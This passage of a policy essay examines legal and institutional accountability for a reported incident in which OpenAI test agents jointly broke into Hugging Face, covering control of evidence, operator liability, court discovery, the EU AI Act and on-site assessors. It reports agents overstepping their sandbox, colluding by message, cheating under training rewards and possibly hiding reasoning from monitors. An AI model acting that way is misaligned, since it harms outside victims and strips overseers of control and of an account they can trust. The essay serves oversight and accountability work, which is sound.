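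| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The model itself, running in a secure simulation |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Training records and earlier versions of the model |

Containing a dangerous model can conflict with investigating it. OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away, but this prevented anyone from rerunning an agent with one message removed to see whether it would still have joined the attack. A company could do both by keeping one encrypted copy and running it for investigators on a machine connected to nothing else.

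### Causing, controlling and proving

Several parties contributed to the attack, but they didn't all have the power to prevent it or the evidence to explain it. The table separates contribution, power and evidence.

| Party | Contribution to the attack | Power to prevent it | Evidence it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trained the models and ran the test with fewer safeguards | Could stop the test or cut off its network access | Transcripts, messages, staff records and the models |
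| Hugging Face | Had weaknesses in its data processing | Could fix them and cancel access keys | A record of the attacker's actions |
| Artifactory's developer | Supplied software with unknown weaknesses | Could repair those it knew about | Details of the weaknesses OpenAI reported to it |
| ExploitGym's creators | Included tasks that turned out to be impossible | Could change the tasks but had no part in running them | The tasks and their own estimate of how many were impossible |
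| Owners of the exposed access keys | Left working keys in public | Could cancel them | Perhaps a record of their accounts' use |

If blame depended only on who contributed to the attack, many parties would share it. The attack might have failed if Hugging Face had closed its weaknesses or if nobody had left access keys on the internet. Considering who had control leaves far fewer parties to blame, because only OpenAI could end the test, and it had several warnings that something was wrong. The agents caused the attack most directly, but they can't pay compensation or stand trial.

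Another reason for OpenAI to answer for the incident is that it held nearly all the evidence about its own conduct. Hugging Face could prove that somebody had broken in, but it would have needed OpenAI's internal records to prove that OpenAI's staff had ignored a warning on June 27. The public knows about the warning because OpenAI chose to publish it.

### When nobody can read the reasoning

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI harder to scrutinise in order to make it more capable. They describe the Hugging Face attack as a conspiracy and group it with similar incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

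The Hugging Face case gives their argument some support. Conspiracy depends on what the participants agreed to and what they knew, and here the messages and reasoning traces showed both. If the agents had exchanged unreadable codes and reasoned without writing anything down, the investigators would have had little more than a list of actions. Working from such a list, Hugging Face mistook 700 agents for one and misjudged their main goal.

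Another incident shows a more basic problem, which is that people can't hold a company responsible for an attack until someone connects the attack to it. Agents from OpenAI attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and independent researchers discovered it only much later.

The difficulty is greater in criminal law, which usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt* explains. The main US federal law against hacking covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that a company could say it had no idea what its program would do, and that prosecutors can't charge the program itself.

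A prosecutor would have to prove what people at the company knew, and no model's activations can show that. The relevant evidence would be alerts, emails and the decision to let the test continue. Access to the model helps to show what the agents were doing and whether anyone could have predicted it, but the company's staff records are often more important for deciding whether a person was at fault. Investigators can read those records however opaque the model is.

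### Holding the operator liable whatever the internals show

The law could avoid much of this problem by making whoever runs an AI system pay for the damage it does, regardless of what the system was computing or what anyone knew. Hugging Face would then have to prove that OpenAI ran the agents, that they broke in, and how much this cost, which it could do with its own logs and OpenAI's public admission. Liability would not depend on the disputed question of whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scoring program.

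Making companies pay for damage regardless of fault could also improve record-keeping. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, the victim knows who ran it, and the law requires proof of fault. A company with detailed logs might have an 80 per cent chance of losing in court, because the logs show that its staff ignored a warning, while a company with no logs might have only a 20 per cent chance. Keeping logs would therefore raise the company's expected payment from $2 million to $8 million. If it had to pay regardless of fault, it would expect to pay $10 million either way, so liability would give it no reason to avoid keeping logs.

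The example depends on the victim knowing whom to sue. If a company without logs had only a 30 per cent chance of being identified, its expected payment would drop to $3 million, and it would again be better off without logs. Operator liability therefore works best alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents, and perhaps a heavier penalty for companies that don't.

According to Common Dreams, a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They aren't automatically liable and can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

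The internal evidence becomes relevant again in deciding whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that it had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to attack another company together. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI's staff had seen agents share messages and reach the internet in May, and take over a server by July. These facts all come from OpenAI's own files.

The operator was also unusually easy to identify here, because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the test. More often, one firm builds a harness around a model it rents from another. If that firm's agent broke into a company, operator liability would make the firm pay even if the fault lay in the model's training. The firm could try to recover the money from the developer, but it would need evidence from inside a model it can't examine.

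Holding the operator liable can compensate a victim without explaining the failure, but engineers still need an explanation to prevent it from happening again. A payment from OpenAI would not have revealed that training had rewarded the agents for cheating, but it would have given the company a strong reason to look for the cause.

### Getting access through the law

A victim who needs internal evidence can ask a court for it. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a case against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a system involved in decisions about care after a hospital stay. Patients lost cover for care that their doctors considered necessary, and the company tried for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026, a federal court ordered it to hand over its policies, training materials, employee performance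 records and documents about its internal AI review board.

The documents on this list concern how people used and supervised the system. Investigators could use them to learn, for example, whether managers pressured staff to follow its predictions, without needing access to its code. But a court order can come years after the harm, and by then a company may have deleted logs or replaced the model unless somebody required it to keep them.

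The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, to be able to record events automatically. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs should help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act doesn't require them to include a model's reasoning or activations.

The European Commission can also demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This is considerably more power than METR had, since METR could not query the research model at all.

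These rights might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The logging duty applies to particular high-risk uses, and an internal hacking test is probably not one of them. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and this exemption may cover the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. The Commission would have a stronger claim to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already public, but that model was behind only about 5 per cent of the agents. Laws that apply only to products on the market can therefore fail to cover serious incidents inside a developer.

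### Assessors who are already on site

The outside investigators reached OpenAI nine days after it connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model four days earlier. Assessors who already worked inside the company could have asked for a secure copy of the model and repeated parts of the test before its use was stopped. They could also have followed the internal investigation as it happened instead of reconstructing it from files that the company selected.

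They might have been even more useful before the attack. An assessor who saw the June 27 alert could have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, and whether similar behaviour had appeared in training. OpenAI's staff had come across parts of the answer in May, June and early July, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't have all the information.

Assessors with permanent access to a company may come to share its assumptions over the years, and they would depend on its goodwill even more than visiting investigators do. A contract could reduce this dependence by letting them publish their findings without the company's approval, except for security details and trade secrets, and by barring the company from dismissing them over an unwelcome report.

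The contract should also state what assessors can do when they find a problem. On June 27, OpenAI's own staff identified the source of the suspicious activity, and the run continued. An outside assessor with no authority over the test could have warned the company but could not have stopped the test. OpenAI is now building tools that let its responders shut down tests quickly. Assessors could have the right to use these tools, or at least to require a named senior manager to decide within a few hours whether to stop the test, and to give a written reason if it continues.
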